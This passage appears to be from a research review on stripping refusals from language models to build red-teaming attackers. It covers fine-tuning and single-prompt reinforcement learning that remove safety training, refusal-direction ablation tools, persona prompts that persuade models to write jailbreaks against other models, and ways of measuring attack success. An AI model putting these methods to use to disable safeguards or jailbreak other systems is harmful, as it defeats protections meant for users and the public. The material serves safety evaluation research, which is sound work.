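Qi and colleagues also trained both models on ordinary instruction data, the kind a company might use to customise a chatbot. The share of replies with the top harm score rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo on one dataset, and from 4.5% to 23.9% on another. For Llama 2 it rose from under 1% to between 12% and 19% on three datasets. These increases were much smaller than those from training on ten harmful examples, but the ordinary data was not designed to weaken the models' safety.

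Qi and colleagues offered two explanations. A network trained on something new tends to forget what it learned earlier, and training a model to be more helpful works against training it to decline. In a typical instruction dataset, nearly every answer does what the prompt asks, so nearly every update makes compliance more likely.

It is less obvious why this should affect harmful prompts, which never appear in such data. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples*, give a short derivation. One training step on a harmless example changes the model's activation on a harmful prompt by

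Δh = −η J_harmful J_harmlessᵀ g

Here g is the direction in which moving the activation on the harmless example increases the loss, and each J lists how strongly the activation on that kind of prompt responds to each weight. Suppose the activation is a single number and the model has two weights, with J_harmless = (1, 0) and J_harmful = (0.5, 0.8). The step changes the harmless activation by −ηg and the harmful one by half as much, −0.5ηg, because both depend on the first weight. If they depended on separate weights, the product would be zero and the refusals would remain.

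Guo and colleagues used this to design harmless data that weakens a model's safety much more than ordinary harmless data does. Refusals usually begin with one of a few stock phrases, and training on the 1,000 examples they designed broke the link between those phrases and the refusal that normally follows. They tested the method on 16 models, including three commercial models that required a larger set of examples. On a common set of harmful requests, the safety score of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B fell from 99.6% to 43.5%, and Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 94.4% to 33.7%. Fine-tuning on ordinary harmless data lowered Llama's score only to 88.5%.

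On a different test, though, fine-tuning on harmless data alone lowered Llama's score from 78.9% to 34.8%. The effect of such fine-tuning on refusals evidently depends heavily on which requests the test includes.

A model modified this way would be awkward to use as a red-teamer. It still declines a third or more of harmful requests, so it will often fail in the middle of a long attack. When the modified models did comply, they tended to begin with the first words of a refusal and then answer. An automatic check that searches for refusal phrases, which many early studies used, would count some of these replies as refusals.

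Researchers disagree about whether LoRA removes refusals better than full fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues found that LoRA worked less well. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (2024), a study of models that process images as well as text, found that LoRA eroded safety more. These results may be compatible, because the 2024 study's training data contained a few harmful examples, which LoRA seems to have learned more readily. Without them, the two methods performed about the same.

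### Reinforcement learning from a single prompt

All of these methods need example answers, whereas reinforcement learning needs only prompts and a way to score the model's output. *Token Buncher* (2025) points out that earlier studies of harmful fine-tuning typically assumed training on example answers, and cites preliminary experiments in which reinforcement learning readily got past defences built against that kind of training.

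In February 2026, Russinovich, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *GRP-Obliteration*, took this to an extreme and removed models' safety training using one prompt with no example answer. The technique underneath, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, is one that developers normally use to make models safer and more helpful, as Microsoft (2026), where the work was done, explains in its own account. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, a scorer rates them, and training makes the better-rated answers more likely. In the usual form of GRPO, the weight given to answer i is

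advantageᵢ = (scoreᵢ − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

Suppose the model writes four answers, and the scorer gives 0 to the three that refuse and 1 to the one that complies. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the compliant answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each refusal about −0.6. Reversing only the scores would train the model to refuse.

If all four answers are refusals with the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. The method works only if the model sometimes complies, or if the scorer rates a slightly more forthcoming refusal above a flat one. This might be why a fairly mild prompt was enough. According to SC Media's *Single prompt can undermine AI safety, Microsoft researchers find*, the prompt asked for an alarming piece of fake news, and 15 language models lost their safety alignment after training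 on it. Training on a single prompt still takes a nontrivial amount of compute, because the model has to write many answers and something has to score each one.

### Removing a refusal and adding a skill

A model that stops refusing questions can appear more capable even if training has not improved its abilities. OpenAI separated the effect of removing refusals from that of increasing capability before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as an adversary with expert staff and a computing budget of perhaps millions of dollars might.

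Reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance with unsafe prompts reduced the model's refusals to nearly 0%, and the model kept its scores on general tests such as graduate-level science questions. The researchers called this model "helpful-only". They then trained further versions for biology, with practice using a web browser, and for cybersecurity, with practice on competition problems.

The model improved substantially in biology, and Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the gain to removing refusals and to the browser. The released model had scored zero on one set of written questions because it refused to answer them, while the trained version did better than human experts. On questions about finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, which the released model hadn't often refused, the trained version stayed below the experts even with training aimed at this weakness.

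The cybersecurity tests are closer to a red-teamer's work. The original model never refused in them, so removing refusals could not improve its scores, and the skill training helped little. Scores on professional-level competition problems rose slightly, within the margin of error. In simulated networks, where a model has to chain many steps together, every version scored zero unless it received hints. The models mismanaged their time, mishandled their tools and abandoned promising approaches too early, which are general agent weaknesses that a model can have even if it never refuses.

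OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers reviewed these tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach OpenAI's "High" level of capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that their training sets were small and their tools basic, so a determined adversary might have got further. The scores also come from a 2025 model, and newer models start with far more skill that they could use once they stop refusing. That makes it more important to ask whether an attacker model with its refusals removed was capable of the task in the first place.

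### Community "uncensored" models

Hobbyists developed another kind of fine-tuning, which leaves refusals out of the training data. Hartford's *Uncensored Models* explains that many early open-weight chatbots were trained on conversations generated by ChatGPT. Some of ChatGPT's answers were refusals, so the chatbots learned to refuse in the same words. Hartford deleted the refusals and any answers that seemed biased, then repeated the original fine-tuning on the remaining data, starting from the base model.

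This differs from the methods above because the model never sees an example of compliance with a harmful request and has no refusal training to undo. It learns to follow instructions in general, without being taught to refuse harmful ones. It is built more like a laboratory's helpful-only model than an ablated one, although people call both filtered and ablated models "uncensored". Filtering is also imperfect. The model card for *WizardLM 1.0 Uncensored Llama2 13b* warns that the base model has leanings of its own and that no model is "truly uncensored". One reader asked Hartford how anybody could identify biased answers without applying a bias of their own. The question is fair, though refusals are much easier to spot than biased answers.

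Hartford's reasons, which had little to do with red-teaming, included fiction with evil characters, cultural differences, and the principle that software on one's own computer should do as its owner asks. Hartford later made the widely used Dolphin models. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found that 30% of 1,643 public applications built on refusal-removed models used Dolphin models, mainly because a popular program for running models locally offers them by default.

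Ablation has since overtaken fine-tuning among people who make such models. 10a Labs counted 3,471 original refusal-removed models published on the model-sharing site Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. In the first months of 2026, a single tool that automates ablation accounted for 54% of new ones. The tool needs only one command, which is much less work than filtering data and retraining a model. Its users made 4.6 models each on average, compared with 2.1 for people who fine-tuned on filtered data, and 49% of them made only one, compared with 69% to 75% for fine-tuning methods. A language model sorted the models without a human check, and about a fifth of them carried no sign of how they were made.

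Some developers combine the two methods. The company Venice.ai commissioned a version of Dolphin made with both fine-tuning and an ablation-style edit, and reported that the model refused 2.2% of requests.

### The two methods side by side

Volkov compared LoRA fine-tuning with ablation on the same two Llama 3 models. Across six categories of harm, the 8-billion-parameter model complied with 86% to 97% of harmful requests after fine-tuning and 86% to 98% after ablation. The larger model complied with 91% to 100% after fine-tuning and 80% to 100% after ablation. Neither method was consistently ahead. These figures count any attempt to comply, however poor the answer. The clearest difference was in school mathematics, where fine-tuning lowered both models' scores more than ablation did. The mathematics test was shortened, however, and the ablated weights came from Arditi and colleagues, so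 the gap may partly reflect differences in how the two groups worked.

| | Fine-tuning | Directional ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Data needed | 10 to several thousand prompts with answers; with reinforcement learning, as little as one prompt and a scorer | A few hundred harmful and harmless prompts, with no answers |
| Computing cost | Minutes to hours on one graphics processor with LoRA; more for full fine-tuning, and for reinforcement learning, which has to generate and score many answers | Usually less, because there is no training: the researcher runs the prompts, averages the activations and tests candidate directions |
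| Access needed | The weights, or a provider's fine-tuning service | The weights |
| What changes in the model | All the weights, or a learned low-rank addition to many matrices | One chosen direction, removed from everything that writes to the residual stream |
| Typical side effects | The model may copy the style and faults of its training answers, and narrow training on harmful ones can affect its conduct more broadly; in Volkov's test, mathematics scores fell from 76% to 68% (8B) and from 92% to 87% (70B) | Harmless prompts shift too, and some reasoning models loop or write gibberish; in Volkov's test, mathematics scores went from 76% to 71% (8B) and stayed at 92% (70B) |

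## Can a prompt alone turn a safety-trained model into a red-teamer?

Persona prompting requires only the text interface that any customer has, not the model's weights or a training service. The tester gives the model a role or a stated purpose that presents attacking another model as acceptable work. This often works, but the weights don't change, so the model keeps its refusal training and can start refusing again at any point in the attack.

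### How a role changes the way a model reads a request

A model computes each word of its answer from all the text before it, so the same request can get a different answer when different text comes before it. In the earlier two-number example, a persona might lower a harmful prompt's component along the refusal direction from 6.4 to 3, which is still above the harmless average of 1.4. Ablation would set the component to zero. How much a persona shifts it depends on the model, the request and the rest of the conversation.

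Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, offer some evidence of what such a shift involves. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to refuse a range of known jailbreaks and fitted a linear map to the change in its activations:

new activation ≈ W × (old activation) + b

I is the matrix that leaves an activation unchanged, so W − I represents what the training added to the activation. They then split W − I into perpendicular directions, ordered by size. The largest direction predicted whether the model would refuse. Some of the smaller ones responded to features such as role-play and hypothetical stories.

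For one hand-written jailbreak, Pan and colleagues traced how much several directions in a middle layer contributed to the main refusal direction in a later layer. The direction that responded mostly to the harmful subject contributed +0.517, and the one that responded to words marking the request as fiction contributed −0.108. The fictional framing therefore offset only about a fifth of the harmful subject's contribution. If personas generally act this way, they weaken a refusal without removing it, and the model complies only if it was already fairly close to doing so.

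Another direction, which responded to the name of the assigned role, contributed +0.094, slightly favouring refusal. That is plausible in a model trained on jailbreaks that assign roles, and it suggests how further safety training could make a model more likely to refuse prompts that use a familiar persona. These numbers come from a single prompt and a model with extra safety training, so they illustrate a possible mechanism but do not establish how large the effect usually is.

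### From harmful answers to written attacks

Shah, Feuillade–Montixi and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation*, tested personas on three leading chatbots of the time. They used one question for each of 43 kinds of content that providers prohibited. With five personas per question, three prompts per persona and three answers per prompt, they collected 1,935 answers from each model. Personas raised the share of answers that a classifier marked as harmful from 0.23% to 42.48% for GPT-4, from 0.23% to 35.92% for Vicuna-33B, and from 1.40% to 61.03% for Claude 2.

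Shah and colleagues describe the GPT-4 result as a 185-fold increase, but the starting rate of 0.23% represents only two harmful answers out of 860. The rates with personas are more reliable, though they are probably too low because the classifier missed about a third of the harmful answers in a hand-checked sample. A bigger problem for measuring refusals is that some of the questions were innocuous as worded. One asked about the roles of men and women in society, which a model has no reason to refuse to discuss. The persona made the answer harmful by supplying offensive opinions, so the increase can't be attributed entirely to fewer refusals.

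For red-teaming, it is more relevant that GPT-4 wrote the attacks itself. Shah and colleagues wrote one prompt that got GPT-4 to help, and it then invented the personas and wrote the prompts for all three targets, including GPT-4. It produced an attack in seconds, while they estimated that a person took one to four hours to produce a successful one.

Kritz, Robinson and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak*, studied this arrangement with much stronger models. An experienced red-teamer at Scale AI, a company that supplies AI training data and tests, talked with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet until it agreed to help attack other models. The red-teamer did not disguise the task as fiction or as something harmless. Kritz and colleagues then gave the unedited conversation to 12 other models, and 10 agreed and wrote attacks.

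The two failures had different causes. The June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes agreed but soon went back to refusing. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, declined because it mistook the harmful goal for a request to itself, according to its chain of thought.

Each willing attacker planned an attack, held a conversation with the target, read a judge's report and tried again with access to its past failures. Kritz and colleagues tested this procedure on 200 harmful behaviours from *HarmBench*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on 97.5% of them against GPT-4o, about as often as expert human red-teamers. The best attacker against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a harder target, was OpenAI's o3. It succeeded on 60.5% of the behaviours, less often than the best existing attack methods.

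These rates depend on many tries. An attacker could use up to ten cycles with each of nine strategies, one of its own choosing and eight from human experts, so a single behaviour could take up to 90 conversations. Attacks from the first cycle almost never worked. The persuaded models were useful mainly because they learned from failed attempts, which is why a refusal partway through is so damaging.

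### Reasoning models as attackers

Kritz and colleagues found that reasoning models improved faster from cycle to cycle than other models did. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026), in *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, tested four reasoning models as attackers in a much simpler setup. Each attacker received one set of instructions and then held ten-turn conversations with no further help. The study used 70 harmful requests and nine targets. Three judge models scored every reply from 0 to 5, where 5 meant detailed guidance that a layperson could follow.

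| Attacker | Requests on which it drew a score of 5 from at least one target | Average score over all replies | Typical conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90% | 1.85 | Often refused to continue once the target had complied |
| Grok 3 Mini | 87% | 2.19 | Kept asking for more detail |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% | 1.70 | Often thanked the target and stopped asking |
| Qwen3 235B | 13% | 0.55 | Revealed its tactics, or tried to prevent the jailbreak |

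The study's headline success rate of 97.14% is the share of requests (68 of 70) on which at least one of the 36 attacker-target pairs reached the top score. It does not measure how likely a given attacker is to beat a given target. Against Claude 4 Sonnet, the four attackers combined reached the top score on only two requests.

Hagendorff and colleagues conclude that reasoning is essential, which seems too strong. Their evidence is that DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason before answering, drew the top score in only 4 of 900 replies (0.4%) with the same instructions. That is well below the share in the main experiment, which ranged from 2.3% to 7.9% depending on the type of harm. The 90% in the table is not a fair comparison. But DeepSeek-V3's average score of 0.89 was higher than that of Qwen3 235B, which does reason, and Kritz and colleagues got good results from non-reasoning models when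 they supplied strategies from human experts.

Whether a model will attack evidently depends on the combination of model and instructions, and nobody can reliably predict it from either alone. DeepSeek-R1 misunderstood its role under Kritz and colleagues' prompts but ranked first among the attackers under Hagendorff and colleagues' prompts. Qwen3 235B was the worst attacker in Hagendorff and colleagues' study, yet smaller models from the same family were the only ones that consistently performed the task for Rahman and colleagues. Hagendorff and colleagues also found that a brief order to attack, with no further instructions, did not work.

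### What persona prompting costs

The main advantage of prompting is that it can be used on closed models, which are usually the most capable. Kritz and colleagues focused on closed models partly for this reason, and partly because fine-tuning removes refusals from open-weight models so easily that persuading them may not be the best approach.

A persuaded model also keeps its abilities in principle, since its weights are unchanged, but the prompt can still impair its performance. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much 28 jailbreaks lowered five Claude models' scores on science questions, mostly biology. Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33.1% of its score on average, while Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% when allowed to think at length. Most of the jailbreaks encoded their text in ciphers, which lowered scores far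 more than role-play and similar devices did. Losses from the latter were generally below 10% in every model stronger than Haiku 4.5.

Multiple-choice questions are very different from a long attack, however. In a preliminary test on an agentic task, where the model has to act over many steps, a subset of the jailbreaks lowered Opus 4.6's score by an average of 40%. Zhu and colleagues used a helpful-only version of the model, which should not have refused anyway, so the loss probably came from the burden of the prompt itself. The figure may overstate the loss from a plain persona if the subset included ciphers. But even among jailbreaks without ciphers, losses grew with the amount of text added, and Kritz and colleagues' method keeps the whole persuading conversation in the attacker's context. The prompted attacker will therefore probably perform below the model's full ability, even though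 its weights are unchanged.

The tester also depends on the provider. The same conversation failed on the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet but worked on the second, released four months later. An update can just as easily make the model refuse, leaving the tester without an attacker. Replacing the model also makes old tests hard to repeat, whereas downloaded weights don't change.

Getting a model to write content that its provider prohibits may also breach the provider's terms of use, even when the purpose is testing. Kritz and colleagues state that they kept to their providers' terms, but others may not be able to. A developer can avoid all of this with its own models. For GPT-Red, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI trained a dedicated attacker, which they wanted to work on any target, including future models, without adapting it to each one.

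### What a reluctant attacker does to a measurement

Kritz and colleagues found that persuaded attackers sometimes "regret" their decision and refuse to continue. Longer attacks give them more chances to refuse. An attacker with a 5% chance of refusing on each turn, independently of the others, will refuse at least once in about 40% of ten-turn attacks (1 − 0.95¹⁰). *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) mentions that GPT-5.4, a newer model, also refused in the middle of security-testing runs, although the paper promotes its own attack model as the alternative.

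Like Llama's empty attacks, these refusals make the target look safer than it is if the test counts them as successful defences. Let a be the share of requests on which the attacker makes a real attempt, and s the share of those attempts that succeed. Then

observed attack success rate = a × s

Suppose real attacks succeed 60% of the time against target A and 30% of the time against target B. If the attacker makes a real attempt on 40% of the requests against A and 80% against B, the measured success rate is 24% for both. The tester would rate them equally safe, though A is twice as vulnerable to real attacks.

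An attacker model may well refuse more often against some targets than others. Owiredu-Ashley (2026), in *ADVERSA*, ran 15 conversations against Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. GPT-4 had refused about 85% of requests to write attacks in preliminary tests, so Owiredu-Ashley used a Llama model fine-tuned to write them. Even this attacker refused three times, always against Gemini. The wording of Gemini's own refusals may have triggered what remained of the attacker's safety training, but with only three refusals, the pattern could also be chance.

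The attacker lost three of 41 rounds across five conversations with Gemini, which averaged 8.2 rounds each, so the bias was probably small in this experiment. Owiredu-Ashley puts the loss at three of Gemini's ten possible turns, which would be serious, but that figure doesn't account for all five conversations. The bias would be far larger with an attacker that refused as often as GPT-4 did.

Dividing the observed rate by a seems an obvious correction. For target A it gives 24/40, or 60%, which is right only if the requests that the attacker refused were as easy as those it attempted. They were probably harder, since a request harmful enough to put off the attacker is likely to put off the target as well. Without that assumption, the tester can only set limits:

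a × s ≤ rate with a fully willing attacker ≤ a × s + (1 − a)

The rate for target A could be anywhere from 24% to 84%. Llama-3.3-70B completed at most 21 of 100 attacks for Rahman and colleagues. With an attacker like that, the range is at least 79 percentage points wide, so the test provides almost no information about the target.

The problem is worse when a model attacks a copy of itself, as in another of Kritz and colleagues' experiments. They point out that a low success rate could mean that the target is robust or that the attacker is incapable. It could also mean that the attacker is reluctant. Stronger refusal training would make the model both harder to break and less willing to attack, so the success rate could fall sharply even if the defence had improved only a little.

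Recording the attacker's refusals separately makes the problem visible, but finding out how the target would have responded requires attacking it with a more willing model. *ANCHOR* (2026) compares an attacker before and after training for the purpose, on ten harmful tasks for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on Haiku 4.5. The trained attacker got the agent to complete all ten tasks, after 8.3 turns on average. Before that training, the attacker refused to write a harmful plan in all ten cases, so the agent completed none of the tasks.

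## What does a model lose when its refusals are removed?

Editing or retraining a model can remove refusals that a persona only suppresses, but it can also damage abilities that an attacker needs. A tester therefore has to measure both which requests the model now complies with and how well it carries them out. Most published figures cover only compliance, and researchers measure even that in different ways.

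### Not refusing, complying and complying well

A model can fail to comply with a request even when it doesn't refuse. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that agreed to a request about making a bomb and then gave a recipe for a sauce. A model can also comply but give a wrong answer, for example by proposing a fix for a program that leaves the bug in place.

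Suppose an edited model refuses 2 of 100 requests, answers 18 with something irrelevant, and attempts the other 80 but gets 40 wrong. Someone advertising the model would presumably quote its residual refusal rate of 2%. Its compliance rate is 80%, and it carries out only 40% of the 100 requests competently.

*SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024), a test of refusals on 440 unsafe requests, counts a reply as compliance if it provides substantial material that directly helps with the request, even if it opens with an apology or an ethical warning. It counts every other reply as a refusal, including one that says "Sure" and then offers nothing useful. By this definition the sauce recipe is a refusal, but a search for refusal phrases would probably count it as compliance.

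### How to tell whether a model complied

The method that takes the least compute is to search each reply for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". A tester can instead use a safety classifier, a model trained to label text as safe or unsafe, or instruct a general chat model to judge the replies.

Xie and colleagues compared these methods with more than 4,000 labels made by people. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that would happen by chance:

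κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Correcting for chance agreement matters because about 70% of the labels in the whole collection were refusals. A judge that called every reply a refusal would agree with people about 70% of the time, but that is also the agreement expected by chance, so its kappa would be 0. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1.

| Method | Kappa with human labels |
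|---|---|
| Keyword search | 0.37 |
| Llama Guard 2 (safety classifier) | 0.39 |
| WildGuard (safety classifier) | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o, with instructions only | 0.79 |
| Chat models fine-tuned on human labels | 0.81 to 0.84 |

The fine-tuned judges had an advantage because they had trained on other replies to the same 440 requests, labeled by the same team. They might agree less with people on new requests. Safety-trained judges can also refuse to judge. When Xie and colleagues told Llama 3 8B to reason step by step before its verdict, its kappa fell to −0.51, because it often reacted to the unsafe request and declined to give a verdict.

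Researchers also disagree about what a judge should look for. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 23 gave no definition of harm and only five developed their own. Most of the others borrowed a definition or left it to the judge.

To see how much the choice of evaluation method matters, researchers ran eight methods on the same replies from ablated models. For Llama 3 8B, OpenAI's moderation service counted 66% of 520 harmful requests as successes, keyword search counted 83%, and one GPT-4o judge counted 97%. Some of this gap reflects different standards. For example, the moderation service has no category for misinformation, so it may not flag a fake news story that another judge would count as harmful. Nobody labelled the replies by hand, so there is no way to tell which figure is most accurate.

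Wan and colleagues labeled replies to a different attack, which rarely worked. Keyword search counted 27 failures as successes and missed seven real successes. With ablated models, it probably errs the other way, missing more successes than it wrongly counts. In *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025), a keyword search counted 72.2% of 900 replies as compliant, while a trained classifier counted 95.7%. The results differed mainly because models gave a warning and then answered anyway. The keyword list that Wan and colleagues tested includes "never" and "is not", which almost any long answer might contain.

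This error could mislead someone who is removing a model's refusals. If keyword matching gives a residual refusal rate of 28% when the true rate is nearer 4%, the obvious response is to edit the model harder, which risks further damage for almost no gain in compliance. Young's later comparison of older and newer models scores refusal and harmfulness separately, so it can show when one does not predict the other.

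### How far the edit moves the model

An ideal edit would leave the model's behaviour on harmless prompts exactly as it was. KL divergence measures how far the edited model's output probabilities have moved from the original's:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) log (P(i) / Q(i))

P(i) is the probability that the original model gives to possible next token i, and Q(i) is the edited model's probability for the same token. The sum runs over all possible tokens, and with natural logarithms the result is in units called nats. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the edit changes their probabilities from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.8, 0.2). Then

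D = 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.2) = 0.106 − 0.069 = 0.037 nats

If the edit changed nothing, every ratio would be 1, every logarithm 0, and the divergence 0.

In the 2025 comparison, Young measured the divergence at the first token of the reply, averaged over 100 harmless prompts. The edits came from Heretic, a program that searches for an edit that leaves few refusals and a low divergence. Across eight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, the divergence ranged from 0.043 for DeepSeek 7B to 1.646 for Qwen2.5 7B. If the original model were certain of its first token, a divergence of 0.043 would mean that the edited model gave that token a probability of 96% (e^−0.043), and a divergence of 1.646 would mean 19%.

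The models with the largest divergence also kept the most refusals, so changing a model a lot evidently does not always make it comply. Qwen2.5 7B still refused 42 of 100 harmful requests by keyword count, and StableLM 2 12B, with a divergence of 1.605, refused 54. Young reports a correlation of 0.87 between divergence and residual refusal, but these two models account for most of it. Among the other six, the correlation is only about 0.3.

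KL divergence is also a poor guide to lost ability. A model that opens with "Here" where it used to open with "Sure" has changed its first token and perhaps nothing else. Equally, a model can start its answer as before and go wrong ten steps later. Young tested three of the eight models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, before and after the same edits:

| Model | KL divergence | GSM8K before | GSM8K after | Change in points |
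|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.043 | 44.58% | 40.11% | −4.47 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 0.248 | 70.89% | 52.08% | −18.81 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.317 | 48.52% | 48.37% | −0.15 |

Of the three models, the one with the largest divergence lost the least ability. This sample is too small to rule out a relationship between divergence and lost ability, but it shows that a small divergence doesn't justify skipping the ability tests.

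### Mathematics suffers most

Young also compared Heretic with two simpler abliteration programs, DECCP and ErisForge, which make a single edit without searching for the best one. The tests were GSM8K, MMLU (questions on 57 academic subjects) and HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene). The table gives the average change in percentage points over the same three models.

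| Test | Heretic | DECCP | ErisForge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | −0.78 | −0.61 | −0.12 |
| GSM8K | −7.81 | −0.13 | −0.28 |
| HellaSwag | −0.56 | −0.25 | −0.08 |

No model lost as much as two points on MMLU or HellaSwag with any of the programs. Heretic's large average loss in mathematics comes mostly from Yi. Young suggests that refusal and mathematical reasoning may partly share the same mechanisms inside a model. If so, any edit that removed Yi's refusals should have lowered its mathematics score. But the score rose by 1.51 points with DECCP and fell by 0.38 with ErisForge, both changes within the margin of error.

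However, the main results of that comparison give refusal counts only for Heretic, so another program may have preserved a model's scores simply because it barely changed the model. A fair test, which Young recommends for future work, would edit the model with each program until the edited versions refused equally often, then compare their remaining abilities.

A simpler explanation is that mathematics is the most sensitive because small errors build up over many steps, as they may in the reasoning models that Yamaguchi and colleagues ablated. If an edit lowers the chance of getting each step right from 99% to 97%, the chance of getting ten steps right falls from 90% to 74%. This explanation is also more worrying for a red-teamer, because errors can build up in the same way over the turns of a long attack.

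### Willing but unable

Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026), in *Willing but Unable*, measured willingness and ability on the same task. They wanted insecure programs to train software that detects security flaws, so they asked three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder to rewrite 70 safe Python programs so that each contained one specified database flaw. The programs came from two collections, one with longer programs and one with shorter ones, and the researchers made each request three times. Automatic scanners checked the results, and two people reviewed everything the scanners flagged.

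| Model | Programs | Refused before the edit | Succeeded before | Refused after the edit | Succeeded after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | Longer | 0% | 32% | 2% | 25% |
| 3B | Shorter | 7% | 50% | 0% | 48% |
| 7B | Longer | 73% | 22% | 0% | 90% |
| 7B | Shorter | 5% | 94% | 0% | 89% |
| 14B | Longer | 100% | 0% | 0% | 88% |
| 14B | Shorter | 100% | 0% | 0% | 97% |

The 14-billion-parameter model refused everything before abliteration, so its results looked like those of a model that couldn't do the task. Removing the refusals showed that it could do the task. The 3-billion-parameter model had rarely refused, and removing its few refusals didn't help. When it failed, it often copied the safe code and added a comment, or changed the wrong part of the program.

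On the longer programs, the 7-billion-parameter model originally attempted 27% of the requests and succeeded on 22% of all requests, or about 81% of those it attempted. After the edit, it attempted every request and succeeded on 90%. The edit seems to have let the model apply an ability it already had to requests it used to refuse.

At least 93% of the edited models' outputs were valid Python in every row of the table, although the KL divergences were between 1.39 and 1.57. By Young's rule of thumb, anything above 1 is a significant shift. Carleo and colleagues instead take the similar divergences across model sizes as a sign that ability survived, which is generous. The valid code is better evidence, but it is subject to a selection effect, because they rejected any edited model that still refused too often, had become noticeably worse at predicting harmless text, or wrote incoherent code,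 and then repeated the edit with other settings. Their results show that abliteration can preserve the ability to write valid Python when somebody checks for damage, but a tester who downloads an edited model doesn't know whether anybody checked it.

### More compliance with little more skill

Isaac and Gervais (*Ablating Safety*, 2026) found a much less favourable trade-off. They gave three small Qwen2.5 models 30 defensive security tasks, such as repairing insecure code, and ten harmful requests outside the permitted work. They removed the refusal direction from the activations as each model ran, without editing the weights. The average security score rose from 0.46 to 0.50 out of 1, while unsafe compliance rose from 0.10 to 0.47.

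Removing refusals had little room to raise scores on the security tasks, because the original models refused only 17% of them. If a refused task scores zero, the models' overall average of 0.46 means they averaged about 0.55 (0.46/0.83) on the tasks they attempted. Removing every refusal would then have raised the overall average by only about 0.09, unless the refused tasks were unusually easy.

Even the gain of 0.04 is doubtful. In a pilot with fewer tasks, the same operation lowered the security scores of all three models. Isaac and Gervais also removed a random direction as a control. This reduced refusals on the security tasks from 17% to 11%, as removing the refusal direction did, but left unsafe compliance at 0.10. So the clearest effect specific to removing the refusal direction was on requests that the models had good reason to refuse. A red-teamer may want that effect, but it isn't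 evidence of greater skill.

Fine-tuning on examples of the security work raised the score to 0.87, with unsafe compliance at 0.13. That score is far above 0.55, so the models must have learned something beyond not refusing. They may have gained security skill or learned to give the kind of answer the scoring rules rewarded. On four repair tasks where Isaac and Gervais could run the repaired code against tests, the pass rate rose only from one in four to two in four.

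### Losses that come from the prompt

Jailbreak prompts don't change a model's weights, but they can still lower the quality of its answers, as Zhu and colleagues found with Claude models. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) named and measured this loss.

Harmful answers are hard to grade, and researchers rarely have a version of the model without refusal training for comparison. Nikolić and colleagues avoided both problems by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers. They instructed or trained Llama 3.1 models to refuse mathematics or biology, used eight attacks to get past those refusals, and compared the accuracy with that of the original models:

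jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy after the attack) / original accuracy

The accuracy after the attack counts only questions that the model answered, so refusals don't affect the tax. Llama 3.1 70B originally solved 93.9% of the school mathematics problems. The most damaging attack, in which a second model keeps rewriting the prompt until the first one answers, had a tax of 91%, reducing accuracy to about 8%. Filling the prompt with examples of compliance reduced accuracy very little. How often an attack got an answer did not predict its tax.

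They also tested refusals that the developer had trained into a model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They reworded arithmetic problems to involve bombs or drug trafficking so that the model refused them. The jailbreaks lowered accuracy by up to 26% compared with problems reworded to involve unicorns and other odd but harmless subjects.

In one study, larger Llama models lost at least as much performance as smaller ones when jailbroken, whereas Zhu and colleagues found that stronger Claude models lost less than weaker ones. The two studies used different jailbreaks, and the Claude models were much newer, so either difference could explain the disagreement.

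None of the eight attacks used ablation, so these losses are not estimates of what a model loses through abliteration. The only attack that changed the weights was fine-tuning on ordinary questions and answers, and it largely preserved accuracy. That is mildly encouraging for weight changes in general. But Nikolić and colleagues had only just added the refusals, and on a single topic, so undoing them may be easier than undoing a developer's refusal training.

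### Changes outside refusal

Ability tests can also miss changes in a model's judgement. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) looked for such changes using a task that gave the models nothing to refuse. Fafuła gave the same briefings on 60 Polish companies to two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 30B, and to an abliterated version of each. The four models predicted whether each company's share price would rise or fall in the coming week, making 21,600 predictions covering 18 weeks.

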